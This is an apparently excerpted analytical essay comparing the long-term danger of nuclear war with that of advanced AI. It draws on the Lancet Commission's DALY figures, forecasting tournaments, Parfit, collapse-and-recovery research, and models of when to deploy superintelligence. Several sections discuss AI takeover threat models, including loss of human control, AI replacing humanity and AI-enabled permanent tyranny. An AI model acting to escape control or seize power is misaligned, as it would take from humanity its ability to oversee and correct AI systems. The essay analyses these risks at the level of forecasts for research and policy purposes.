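The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a large group of health researchers, measured both dangers in healthy years lost. It presented its findings in Berlin on 11 October 2026, after three years of work. Its co-chairs are Christopher Murray, director of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington, and Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund. The Commission examined hundreds of possible threats and picked 17 that could do the most damage between 2025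 and 2100 and that governments could realistically act on.

The Commission placed only two threats in its top class, for those that could cause human extinction: nuclear conflict followed by famine, and malicious use of AI, including to make new biological weapons. *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100* (2026) reports that the Commission considers both risks low. The Commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely this century. It also left out mirror life, organisms that would be built from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses. Nobody has made any yet, and Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reports that the Commission thought it too early to quantify the danger.

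The Commission measured each threat in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to death, illness or disability. Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) gives most of the main results.

| Threat | DALYs that action could avoid, 2025–2100 |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion |
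| Income inequality | 13.8 billion |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 billion |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion |

For nuclear conflict, the Commission also estimated about 133 million avoidable deaths. One billion DALYs is roughly the toll of two COVID-19 pandemics, so each of the two extinction threats is equivalent to about twenty such pandemics. The Commission estimated each threat separately, so adding the figures together would count some lost years more than once.

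Each of these numbers is a probability-weighted difference between two futures, not the toll of a nuclear war or an AI attack. World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* calls the measure "cumulative expected amenable" DALYs, meaning the gap between a plausible best and a plausible worst scenario for each threat. Europa Press confirms that the nuclear and AI totals take likelihood into account, as they would have to, since killing all 8.2 billion people now alive would cause over 300 billion DALYs if each had 40 healthy years left.

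The nuclear figure of 133 million expected deaths is close to the 160 million in the middle case above. If the Commission used odds like the tournament's, extinction alone can't account for the figure, because even the nuclear experts' 0.55 per cent gives only 45 million deaths. Wars that leave survivors probably account for most of it. *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) says the Commission's nuclear outcomes range from no deaths to extinction, which has the same threshold as in the tournament.

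Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traces the AI odds to the tournament, in which superforecasters gave a 0.4 per cent chance of extinction and AI specialists gave 3 per cent. Cribb reports a collective figure of 10 per cent instead, but Anderson's numbers match the tournament's published medians. The Commission has therefore converted four-year-old forecasts into a new unit, so its AI total shouldn't count as an independent estimate of the risk.

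Those odds also fit the Commission's label, "malicious AI", poorly, because the tournament asked about extinction from AI of any kind, including AI acting outside human control. The Commission did consider loss of control. Cribb quotes a passage from its report that lists it as the final pathway to disaster, after engineered plagues, attacks on government and social systems, and the deliberate destruction of financial systems. It is unclear how much of the 10.4 billion DALYs comes from that pathway, and a loss of control that left people healthy would add almost nothing to the total.

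AI's 11 per cent lead over nuclear conflict means very little. The nuclear figures imply 70 DALYs per death, more healthy years than the average person has left, so they probably include illness and hunger among survivors. At the same rate, the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI gives about 2.3 billion DALYs, a quarter of the nuclear total, while the specialists' estimate gives about 17 billion, nearly twice the nuclear total. The ranking therefore depends far more on which forecasters the Commission trusted than on anything in its health modelling. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a podcast summary from before the launch, called malicious AI a "wildcard", which seems accurate.

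The Commission's measure also includes children born at any time before 2100, so it doesn't count only harm to people alive today. Anyone who sets the far future aside to choose between AI and nuclear war would also have to consider obesity, which accounts for more than twice as many avoidable DALYs as either of them and has much better evidence behind its figure. Without choosing between threats, the Commission asks governments for health systems that are ready for many kinds of emergency, much more investment in innovation, and a permanent monitor that keeps the estimates up to date.

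### What governments should pay to protect their own citizens

Spending money on a danger may not reduce it, even if the expected loss is large. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), the catastrophic risk researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue that the benefits to present citizens alone justify far more government spending on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They think the usual longtermist argument goes too far, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people now living, which no democracy could accept.

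Shulman and Thornley use the method American agencies already apply to road safety and air pollution. An agency estimates how many deaths a rule would prevent and multiplies that number by the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying and is usually $10 million or more in the United States. Shulman and Thornley project that a set of preventive measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and cut the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

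If such a catastrophe would kill half of the roughly 340 million people in the United States, cutting its risk by 0.1 percentage points would save 170,000 American lives on average, at no more than about $2.4 million each. With each life valued at $10 million, the programme would break even if it cut the risk by only 0.024 points.

The argument is weakest on whether a programme could achieve even that much. Nobody can observe a change of 0.024 percentage points in the chance of a nuclear war, so the size of the cut is a judgement about policies, and a government could spend $400 billion on things that do nothing. But the required cut is small compared with most estimates of the nuclear risk. Rodriguez puts the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.38 per cent a year, which adds up to 3.7 per cent over a decade. If that war would kill half of all Americans, a $400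 billion programme would pay for itself by removing one part in 160 of the risk. If her average excluded the false-alarm model, which raises it, the programme would have to remove about one part in 55.

For AI, the answer depends much more on how fast the technology advances. If progress is rapid, the 2026 panel forecasts a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030, and a programme that saved as many lives per point would have to remove about 1/42 of that risk. If progress is slow, the chance is 0.08 per cent, and the programme would have to remove nearly a third of it. Work done now could also reduce the danger in the 2030s and 2040s, which would make it better value than these figures imply. A government that expects slow progress and cares only about the next few years would still have a stronger case for spending on preventing nuclear war.

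The ranking can differ between countries too, because each government counts mainly its own citizens. Americans would be targets in a war with Russia, and many could starve after a war between India and Pakistan. New Zealanders could probably feed themselves after either war, but they would be no safer than anyone else from an AI system capable of killing everyone. New Zealand's government therefore has reason to rank AI higher than the American government does, even if the two agree on every probability.

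## What would a nuclear war that humanity survives cost the long-term future?

Nuclear war and AI look about equally dangerous to people alive today. Longtermists also count everyone who might live later, so their comparison of the two risks depends heavily on what the survivors of a nuclear war and their descendants would do.

### Parfit's three outcomes

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, though he thought most people would believe the opposite.

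If only deaths count, the majority is right. At today's population, the 99 per cent war would kill about 8.1 billion people, and total extinction would kill only 82 million more. Parfit was thinking about what would follow, since the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If civilisation's whole possible history were compressed into a day, its past would take up a fraction of a second. Survivors who rebuilt would still have nearly all of that future.

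He expected classical utilitarians to agree with him because they would mourn the lost happiness. He also expected agreement from people who care little about the sum of happiness but a lot about science, art and progress towards a just world, because the highest achievements in these probably lie ahead. McMahan (1986) likewise criticised a common "red or dead" argument about nuclear deterrence for ignoring the effects of nuclear war on future generations.

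Later longtermists quantified the idea. In an example from *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill assume an expected future population of a trillion trillion. They estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut the risk of extinction this century by 1 in 2.2 million. That is about 200 million extra lives per $100, on average, compared with 0.025 for the best ways of helping people now.

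Many people deny that lives which never begin are a loss. Someone who never exists cannot miss anything, so if only harm to particular people matters, extinction adds little beyond the last 82 million deaths. Parfit replied that our choices affect which people are born. If a reckless energy policy causes a disaster centuries later, its victims might never have existed under a safer policy. The reckless policy was therefore worse for none of them, yet it still seems wrong. He concluded that ethics needs an impersonal principle about how many lives there are and how good they are.

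But the simplest such principle, that more total happiness is always better, ranks a vast population with lives barely worth living above ten billion people with excellent lives. Parfit could not accept this, and he admitted that he had not found a theory that avoids both problems. In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, Adams (1989) questioned the move to impersonal principles. The argument from science and art avoids some of these difficulties, but it gives no obvious way to weigh lost discoveries and artworks against billions of deaths.

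The gap between the two wars also shrinks if humanity would not last long anyway. With a 10 per cent chance of extinction in every century, humanity could expect to last about ten centuries rather than ten million. At today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year, the lives lost to extinction would then be about 16 times the number lost in the 99 per cent war, rather than 16 million times.

Another objection, from Grilo, is that a new intelligent species might evolve after human extinction. Humans evolved 66 million years after the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs, and from this he calculates a 0.05 per cent chance that no such species would evolve within a billion years of a similar extinction. This estimate is weak because it relies on a single case, which we can observe only because it produced us.

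The assumption that survivors of a war that kills 99 per cent of people would recover matters more for ranking nuclear war against AI than these objections, none of which addresses it. If there were a 10 per cent chance that they never recovered, the expected loss from that war would include a tenth of the future Parfit wanted to protect.

### Collapse without recovery

Civilisational collapse here means that industrial farming, water, power, transport and government fail worldwide. The fear is that survivors would never rebuild these systems, leaving a small farming population that would last until a natural disaster wiped it out.

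Luisa Rodriguez studied part of this problem in 2020, asking whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction. She thinks extinction would be very unlikely after a catastrophe that kills 90 per cent of people, wrecks infrastructure and causes a nuclear winter. She thinks it would still be fairly unlikely if 99.99 per cent died, leaving 800,000 survivors, but would become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

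Part of her case is that survivors would live in scattered groups, every one of which would have to fail. If the groups fail independently,

chance that everyone dies = (chance that one group dies out)^(number of groups)

Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, each facing the same risk, it is 45 per cent. The first figure could be much too low because it assumes that the groups die out independently. Ten small groups that depend on the same harvest behave like one large group, and a nuclear winter would damage many harvests at once.

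Survivors could also die from a lack of skill. More than 100 men on the Franklin expedition died in an Arctic where Inuit hunters had lived for thousands of years. But Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people already farm for subsistence. She also expects leftover food and goods to keep some of the others alive for one to ten years, which would give them time to learn.

Humanity could survive a nuclear war without recovering, and Rodriguez left indefinite stagnation out of her analysis. MacAskill discusses this possibility in his book *What We Owe the Future*, and the video series A Happier World summarises his case. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans but did little harm to Europe's technological and economic development. In Hiroshima, limited rail service resumed within days of the bombing, and the population returned to its previous level within a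 decade. A war that killed 99 per cent of people would leave 80 million, about as many as lived in 2500 BC. Unlike people then, the survivors would have machines to take apart, libraries, and probably some engineers and chemists.

Hiroshima's recovery is weaker evidence than it seems that the world could recover from a global nuclear war, because the rest of Japan could send help. After a global war, help could come only from regions that had escaped the worst of it. Survivors would probably also need coal to industrialise again, and people are using up the coal that is easiest to reach. MacAskill still thinks recovery is likely, though it could take centuries.

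Estimates of how long recovery would take vary widely. Ladish (2020), in *Update on civilizational collapse research*, expects full recovery within a few decades to a couple of hundred years, especially if some states keep functioning. If survivors went back to foraging, the pace of past transitions suggests recovery would take about 5,000 years. Even that delay hardly matters on Parfit's scale, since 5,000 years is 1/200,000 of a billion years. The long-term future would lose much only if humanity never recovered or if something went wrong during the recovery.

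In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), Nick Beckstead, then at what is now Coefficient Giving, explained why he was less confident about recovery. The scientific and social progress of the last few centuries has no parallel, and historians disagree about its causes. The economic historian Joel Mokyr told him that industrialisation needed an unusual scientific culture that arose in Europe. The historian David Christian thought people were more or less bound to learn to use fossil fuels, because separate parts of the world had developed along similar lines. If Mokyr is right, a war that destroyed the main centres of science might also destroy a culture that survivors could not easily recreate from books.

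History doesn't include a fair test either. The two world wars and the 1918 flu each killed less than about 5 per cent of humanity. The Black Death killed a far larger share, but it struck before rapid progress had begun, so it could not have interrupted that progress. Beckstead compared humanity to the owner of a young redwood who has no idea how trees work and is about to cut off 40 per cent of its branches. The tree will probably live, but the owner can't be sure it will grow to full height.

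Beckstead guessed that recovery was much more likely than not. Even a modest chance of failed recovery would support his argument, because survivable catastrophes are so much more likely than extinction. On the superforecasters' 2022 figures, nuclear catastrophes with survivors would do as much long-term damage as nuclear extinction if 1.9 per cent of them led to permanent collapse. Beckstead thought extinction and failed recovery were risks of roughly similar size for most dangers, with AI the most likely exception.

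### A second catastrophe

A nuclear war could also be an existential risk factor, leaving humanity less able to survive other catastrophes. A reader of *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave the example of a world that had permanently lost industrial technology and could no longer deflect an asteroid.

Natural dangers alone add little to the risk of extinction unless humanity stays weakened for a very long time. If a typical mammal species survives for a million years, the chance of a natural extinction is about 0.02 per cent during a 200-year recovery and 0.5 per cent during a 5,000-year one. Human-made dangers could be worse, because survivors might keep dangerous technologies while losing the institutions that controlled them. During the Cold War the Soviet Union secretly employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons.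 One of Grilo's critics fears that an all-out war would release the whole arsenal of such a programme at once while wrecking the defences against disease. Grilo asked for evidence, and the critic did not address the point again.

What matters is how much the war changes the danger, since a world at peace faces engineered diseases and advanced AI too:

share of the future lost = existential risk after a war − existential risk without one

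Suppose all other dangers this century add up to a 10 per cent existential risk. If a nuclear war that humanity survived raised that risk to 11 per cent, the expected loss would be 1 per cent of the future's value. If the war lowered the risk to 9 per cent, it would leave the future better off, judged only by its effect on existential risk.

Some people take that second possibility seriously because survivors might be more careful, and slower technological progress might give them longer to prepare for new dangers. Beckstead was unconvinced. He argued that people tend to draw narrow lessons from disasters, and that the 1918 flu did nothing to prepare the world for nuclear weapons. One reader objected that a nuclear war, unlike the flu, would be a failure of cooperation between governments, so it might teach a more general lesson. Beckstead answered that devastating wars had not made countries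 much better at cooperating on climate change. 80,000 Hours considers the overall effect unclear, and points out that survivors in a southern refuge would probably keep much of today's technology and therefore face many of the same dangers.

### What kind of world would recover?

Haydn Belfield wrote the chapter on collapse and recovery in the academic collection *How Worlds Collapse*. In a comment under A Happier World's summary, he called both extinction after a collapse and permanent collapse unlikely, though not impossible. He thinks the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, since they could be much worse for future progress than today's. MacAskill has also said that a war's effect on the recovered civilisation's values could plausibly matter more than its effect on the chance of extinction.

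Even without a nuclear winter or a collapse, a war between Russia and NATO could ruin most of the world's rich democracies and leave China or another autocracy dominant. Surviving governments might also become less free, because plans for keeping a state running after an attack tend to be less democratic than normal rule. Beckstead adds that tolerance and equality may depend on the same fragile institutions as science, so a war that damaged those institutions could harm all three.

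Still, regimes fall and values change. Two hundred years of tyranny would be terrible for everyone who lived under it, but on Parfit's scale the loss would be only slightly larger than that from a 200-year delay. The loss becomes large only if something makes the tyranny permanent, and the cause most often suggested is advanced AI controlled by whoever won the war. 80,000 Hours thinks such a lock-in is very unlikely and that it is very hard to predict which way any change in values would go.

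There is little evidence to settle how a nuclear war that humanity survives would affect the long-term future. After the Black Death, labour was scarce, wages in Western Europe rose, and serfdom all but disappeared there, which few people in 1350 could have foreseen. The Second World War ended with the defeat of fascism, but it might have ended differently. Ruhl thinks researchers can only speculate about questions such as whether democracies would cope with a nuclear war better or worse than autocracies, and whether a totalitarian power would emerge from it.

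### The dispute over indirect risk

Grilo's estimate of 6 in a trillion a year covers only extinction, but he argued that it was still a good guide to nuclear war's long-term importance. By one estimate, a Russian first strike could destroy at most 65,300 square kilometres, or 3.4 per cent of the world's urban area, so he thought global collapse very unlikely and full recovery from one extremely likely. He also complained that people in these debates begin with famine and, when analysis shows that famine is unlikely to kill everyone, retreat to vaguer dangers that nobody can check.

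One critic, who had co-written a paper on how AI could make a regime permanent, thought that "most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons" was indirect, through a breakdown in cooperation, the release of bioweapons or a dictator's values becoming permanent. Grilo replied that counting only extinction also leaves out most of AI's long-term danger. He noted that Metaculus forecasters thought an AI dystopia by 2050 was about five times as likely as AI wiping out humanity. The critic answered that extinction still makes up a much larger share of the total risk from AI than of the total risk from nuclear war.

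That answer can change which risk is larger in the tournament figures. An earlier version of 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* put the indirect risk at about ten times the direct one. At that ratio, the superforecasters' forecast for nuclear extinction implies a total nuclear risk of 0.8 per cent, about twice their 0.38 per cent for extinction from AI. But if AI dystopias are five times as likely as AI extinction, AI's total rises to 2.3 per cent, nearly three times the nuclear total.

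The factor of ten has little support. 80,000 Hours used the same factor for several other dangers, a choice another commenter called arbitrary, and has since dropped it from the nuclear profile. Ord has said that in *The Precipice* he treated collapse as roughly ten times as likely as direct extinction but with a 90 per cent chance of recovery, which roughly doubled the total risk. He did not count the harm done by living on the brink of a war that never happens.

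A nuclear war could destroy NATO's democracies whether or not it could kill everyone, so a lower estimate of the direct extinction risk should raise the ratio of indirect to direct risk and leave the indirect risk unchanged. Grilo once argued that if the direct risk is astronomically low, an indirect risk ten times as large must be astronomically low too, but the ratio need not stay at ten.

Even so, the critic who pressed the indirect case had favoured giving nuclear risk less than 1 per cent of the marginal funding that goes to AI, not counting nuclear work that bears on AI. To the critic, AI risks looked larger, nearer, more neglected and easier to reduce.

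### Thirty per cent of what?

All the routes to lasting damage can go into one expression:

expected long-term loss = chance of war × share of future value lost if it happens

The second term combines how likely permanent damage is with how bad it would be. A value of 1 per cent could mean a 1 in 100 chance of losing all of the long-term future's value, or a certain loss of one hundredth of it.

80,000 Hours puts the chance of a nuclear war of any size in the next hundred years at 20 to 50 per cent, and the table uses 30 per cent. For AI, the table uses estimates of the chance of extinction from superforecasters (0.38 per cent) and AI specialists (3 per cent), and Ord's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe (10 per cent). It assumes that each of these outcomes would mean losing the whole future.

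| Share lost if war happens | Expected loss from nuclear war | If AI risk is 0.38% | If AI risk is 3% | If AI risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03% | AI 13 times larger | AI 100 times larger | AI 330 times larger |
| 1% | 0.3% | AI 1.3 times larger | AI 10 times larger | AI 33 times larger |
| 10% | 3% | Nuclear 8 times larger | Equal | AI 3.3 times larger |

On the superforecasters' AI figure, nuclear war is the larger long-term danger if the average war would reduce the value of the future by more than 1.3 per cent. The threshold is 10 per cent on the specialists' figure and 33 per cent on Ord's.

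The assumption about AI could be wrong in either direction. The first two AI figures exclude cases in which people survive but permanently lose control, so they may be too low. But Carl Shulman pointed out in a comment on Beckstead's post that an AI system that replaced humanity could leave its own civilisation. The loss would then depend on how much less valuable that civilisation was than the one humans might have built.

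The 30 per cent chance of nuclear war also includes wars with only a few detonations, which would probably do little permanent damage. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a war that kills over a tenth of humanity, and only wars that large affect the long-term future, then those wars must cause an average loss of 3 per cent for the average across all nuclear wars to be 1 per cent. For the overall average to be 10 per cent, they must cause an average loss of 30 per cent.

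Published estimates cover most of this range. In a 2022 paper by David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a nuclear winter, the loss from a full-scale war is 7 per cent of the long-term future in one model and 24 per cent in another. In the next table, full-scale war is given a 10 per cent chance, and the loss is averaged over all nuclear wars. The figures for 80,000 Hours and Ord are derived from their totals for existential risk.

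| Estimate | Share lost in the average war | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, current profile | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Ord | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Denkenberger, lower model | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Denkenberger, higher model | 8% | 2.4% |

Some of the difference comes from definitions. Denkenberger explained in a comment on 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons problem profile* that a loss of long-term potential can include harms too small to count as existential catastrophes, such as slightly worse values built into a lasting AI system. He recalled that an older version of the profile put the loss at 30 per cent.

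The highest expected loss in the table is 240 times the lowest, but most estimates of the chance of some kind of nuclear war this century fall between 20 and 80 per cent, a factor of four. Better forecasts of war would therefore do little to settle the long-term ranking. The share of the future lost if war comes matters far more, and hardly anyone has studied it. Rodriguez spent five to ten hours on how people would survive the first years after a collapse, and her analysis left out stagnation and tyranny, which would have to account for most of a 10 per cent loss.

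## Does it matter that nuclear danger recurs every year while AI danger may come once?

A nuclear war could start in any year in which states have nuclear weapons. Much of the danger from AI may come during a single change, when people first build systems that could overpower humanity. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished *state risks*, which come from remaining in some condition, from *step risks*, which come from moving to a new one. Ord uses the same distinction in *The Precipice* but calls step risks *transition risks*.

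A state risk grows with time. An asteroid, for example, is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, so there is some reason to deal with it quickly. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that the total danger of a transition usually doesn't depend on how long the transition takes, so hurrying and delaying both need a specific argument. When Andy Fitch interviewed Ord about the book, he described state risks as ones to meet as fast as possible and transition risks as ones to manage as sustainably as possible.

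The forum's entry links state risks with nature and transition risks with human inventions, of which AI is perhaps the clearest case. Nuclear war doesn't fit that pattern, because people created the danger, yet it builds up every year like a state risk.

Ord's estimates for nuclear war and AI both cover a whole century, so they already include the risk that accumulates each year. Nuclear war therefore doesn't deserve extra weight just because it recurs. Recurrence still matters because the total nuclear risk depends on how long the danger lasts, and AI could change how long that is.

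### How many years count?

A constant yearly risk of *r* gives a cumulative risk of 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵀ over *T* years. The table uses a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent for a nuclear war of any size, a figure between Rodriguez's estimates for a US–Russia war and for any nuclear war.

| Years | Chance of at least one nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 2.5% |
| 14 | 6.8% |
| 20 | 9.5% |
| 75 | 31% |

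Published forecasts of AI timing cover much of this range. Digg reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, about a year away. In a debate the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation, about 14 years away. Neither milestone would end nuclear danger by itself, so even someone who agrees with Legg might use the five-year row.

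If advanced AI will either kill everyone or make nuclear war practically impossible, perhaps by helping governments settle their disputes, then work to prevent nuclear war can matter only in the years before that AI arrives. In the middle case for people alive today, nuclear war accounted for 160 million expected deaths by 2100 and AI for 190 million. If nuclear danger ends in 2040, the nuclear figure falls to about 30 million, far below the figure for AI.

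But humanity might survive the arrival of AI with its nuclear rivalries intact. With AI five years away,

total nuclear risk = 2.5% + (chance that nuclear danger outlasts AI's arrival × 28.9%)

The last figure is the chance that the first nuclear war comes in the remaining 70 years, if the yearly risk stays the same. Once the chance that nuclear danger persists after AI arrives exceeds about 9 per cent, most of the total risk of nuclear war falls in those later years. Short timelines therefore make nuclear danger brief only if one is also more than 90 per cent confident that AI will end it, for good or ill.

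### One-year cuts and lasting cuts

Money spent today reduces the risk in those later years only if its effects last. A diplomatic effort that calms one crisis might halve the risk for a year, while a secure crisis network might lower each year's risk by a tenth. The next table shows how many percentage points each would take off the chance of a nuclear war, assuming a starting risk of 0.5 per cent a year.

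| Change | If the danger lasts 5 years | 14 years | 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the risk for one year | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Cut it by a tenth every year | 0.25 | 0.66 | 2.6 |

Over five years the two cuts are equally useful, but over 75 years the lasting one achieves about 15 times as much. Few agreements last that long. New START lasted about 15 years, and cutting the risk by a tenth for 15 years would lower the total risk over 75 years by about 0.5 percentage points.

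The benefit of cutting a one-off transition risk doesn't have to be added up over the years. If AI has a 3 per cent chance of causing extinction, as the AI specialists in the 2022 tournament thought, removing a tenth of that risk lowers the chance of extinction by 0.3 percentage points, whenever the transition comes. The nuclear figures, however, are for wars of any size, so the comparison depends on how much of the long-term future the average nuclear war destroys. If it destroys 1 per cent, the lasting nuclear cut saves 0.026 per cent of the future over 75 years, and the AI cut is worth about 11 times as much. If it destroys 10 per cent, the two cuts are worth nearly the same over 75 years, but over five years the AI cut is worth about 12 times as much.

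The comparison assumes that each reduction in risk costs the same, but nobody knows whether that is true. It also ignores that work on the AI transition is useless once the transition is over, whereas nuclear work would still have a purpose if the weapons remained. That favours doing the AI work first, provided that people who know how to negotiate and verify nuclear agreements can still be hired later.

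### What is survival worth if more danger follows?

In the table above, halving the risk for one year achieves less when the danger lasts longer, because a war avoided this year may happen later anyway. David Thorstad uses a similar point in *High risk, low reward* to challenge the longtermist case for preventing extinction.

Thorstad starts with a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. Then

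expected value of the future = *v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

If the risk is 20 per cent a century, the future is worth four centuries like this one, and if the risk is 0.1 per cent, it is worth nearly a thousand. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century in either case, because a tenth of a higher risk is a larger reduction but there is less of a future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. If the risk started at 20 per cent, even cutting it by a tenth in every future century would be worth only 0.56 of a century.

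Longtermists can avoid this result if humanity is living through a short "time of perils", after which the risk becomes very low. Thorstad calculates the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk in that case, assuming a 20 per cent risk per century until the perils end. The values are expressed in centuries like the present one.

| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
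|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend but who, if they survive, will probably live a long and happy life. It makes sense for that person to spend heavily on safety. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

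Thorstad doubts that the perils will end soon. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would reduce the risks enough to end them. Uniting the world's countries would help, since each would stop ignoring the harm to the others. But several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of humanity, so unity would make survival at most 20 times as important to their governments, and Thorstad thinks the risk would have to fall by a much larger factor.

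This argument alone does little to rank nuclear war against AI. Removing a 1 per cent chance of extinction this century protects the same future whether the danger is nuclear war or AI. Thorstad's result lowers the value of both kinds of work compared with causes such as reducing poverty.

It does limit which assumptions can be combined. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the other risks. Many people who put AI first rely on something like this. If they are right, nuclear work can make a difference for only a few years, but an existential catastrophe in those years would destroy an unusually safe and valuable future. If they are wrong, nuclear danger continues for much longer, and surviving the AI transition is worth less than they thought.

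### Would faster growth shorten the danger?

If danger accumulates with time, one response is to get through the dangerous period sooner. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, build a model of this idea. In its simplest form, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology:

total risk at a level of technology = yearly risk at that level × years spent there

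Adding this up over all the levels gives the cumulative risk, which determines the chance of survival. Faster growth reduces the years spent at each level. If the world spends 40 years at a level with a 0.5 per cent yearly risk, the chance of disaster is 18 per cent. Halving that time reduces the chance to 9.5 per cent. Stopping growth altogether would eventually be fatal, because the world would stay at a risky level for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point about returning to the technology of 1924, which might lower the yearly risk but would force people to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

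Faster growth helps only if technology eventually becomes very safe. Otherwise a catastrophe is certain, and faster growth only changes when it happens. The paper's case for optimism is that people value safety more as they become richer, because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying. A sensible government would therefore give up more consumption to reduce risk. The yearly risk could then rise at first and later fall. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have also looked for it in pollution.

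Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model, by Aschenbrenner, for treating consumption as the source of danger, when most people who worry about extinction worry about new technology. In the 2024 version the risk rises directly with technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers the criticism. Thorstad's other objection is harder to answer. The optimistic results assume that somebody chooses safety policy well for everyone, but real countries suffer only part of the harm from a global disaster and would rather let others pay for safety.

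In a 2019 discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected that fear of conquest can drive spending on war and dangerous technology no matter how rich countries become. Nuclear weapons are a good example. The large cuts in warheads since the 1980s show that rich states can reduce the danger, but wealth has not made the nuclear powers willing to give up their arsenals.

Transition risks give less reason to hurry. If developing each new technology carries a fixed risk, developing it sooner doesn't change the total. If moving faster makes each step more dangerous, faster growth raises the transition risk while lowering the state risk. In the newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

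2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, goes too far for AI when it takes the newer version as showing that slowing down in the face of danger is usually a mistake. The 2024 paper's main result is about speeding up all technology together, and the paper warns that this result does not cover bringing some technologies forward without the rest. A race that improves AI faster than the means of controlling it falls outside the result for that reason.

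### Is nuclear danger a reason to hurry AI?

Advanced AI might protect humanity from other threats, so waiting for it has a cost. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, sets this cost against the benefit of extra time for safety work. Suppose the other threats carry a yearly existential risk of *b*, and safety work reduces the risk of launching AI by a proportion *s* each year. The best time to launch is when

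risk of launching AI = *b* / (*b* + *s*)

In Binder's example, AI risk falls by 10 per cent a year and other threats add 0.1 per cent a year, so the right moment comes when AI risk has fallen to about 1 per cent.

If nuclear war were the only other threat, the wait would be much longer. A 0.5 per cent yearly chance of war, with 1 per cent of the future lost in the average war, gives a *b* of 0.005 per cent. AI should then be delayed until its own risk falls to about 1 in 2,000. Starting from 10 per cent, that would take around 50 years of steady safety progress. Nuclear danger therefore gives someone concerned with the long-term future very little reason to rush AI.

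A government might instead apply the same formula to its own survival. If it put the yearly chance of its destruction in a nuclear war at 1 per cent, it would launch AI at a risk of 9 per cent. Binder worries that actors who care mainly about their own survival will take larger risks than are good for humanity.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people alive today and favours launching much sooner. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. People now have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that a successful launch would extend this to 1,400 by ending ageing. If the only alternative is never to launch, these numbers imply that launching at once increases life expectancy even with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone.

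Waiting for safer AI is often better still. In the basic version, the best delay is

(1 / *s*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *s*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the initial risk from AI, *s* is the continuous rate of safety progress, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch. If AI risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is about nine years. If it starts at 10 per cent, there should be no delay at all.

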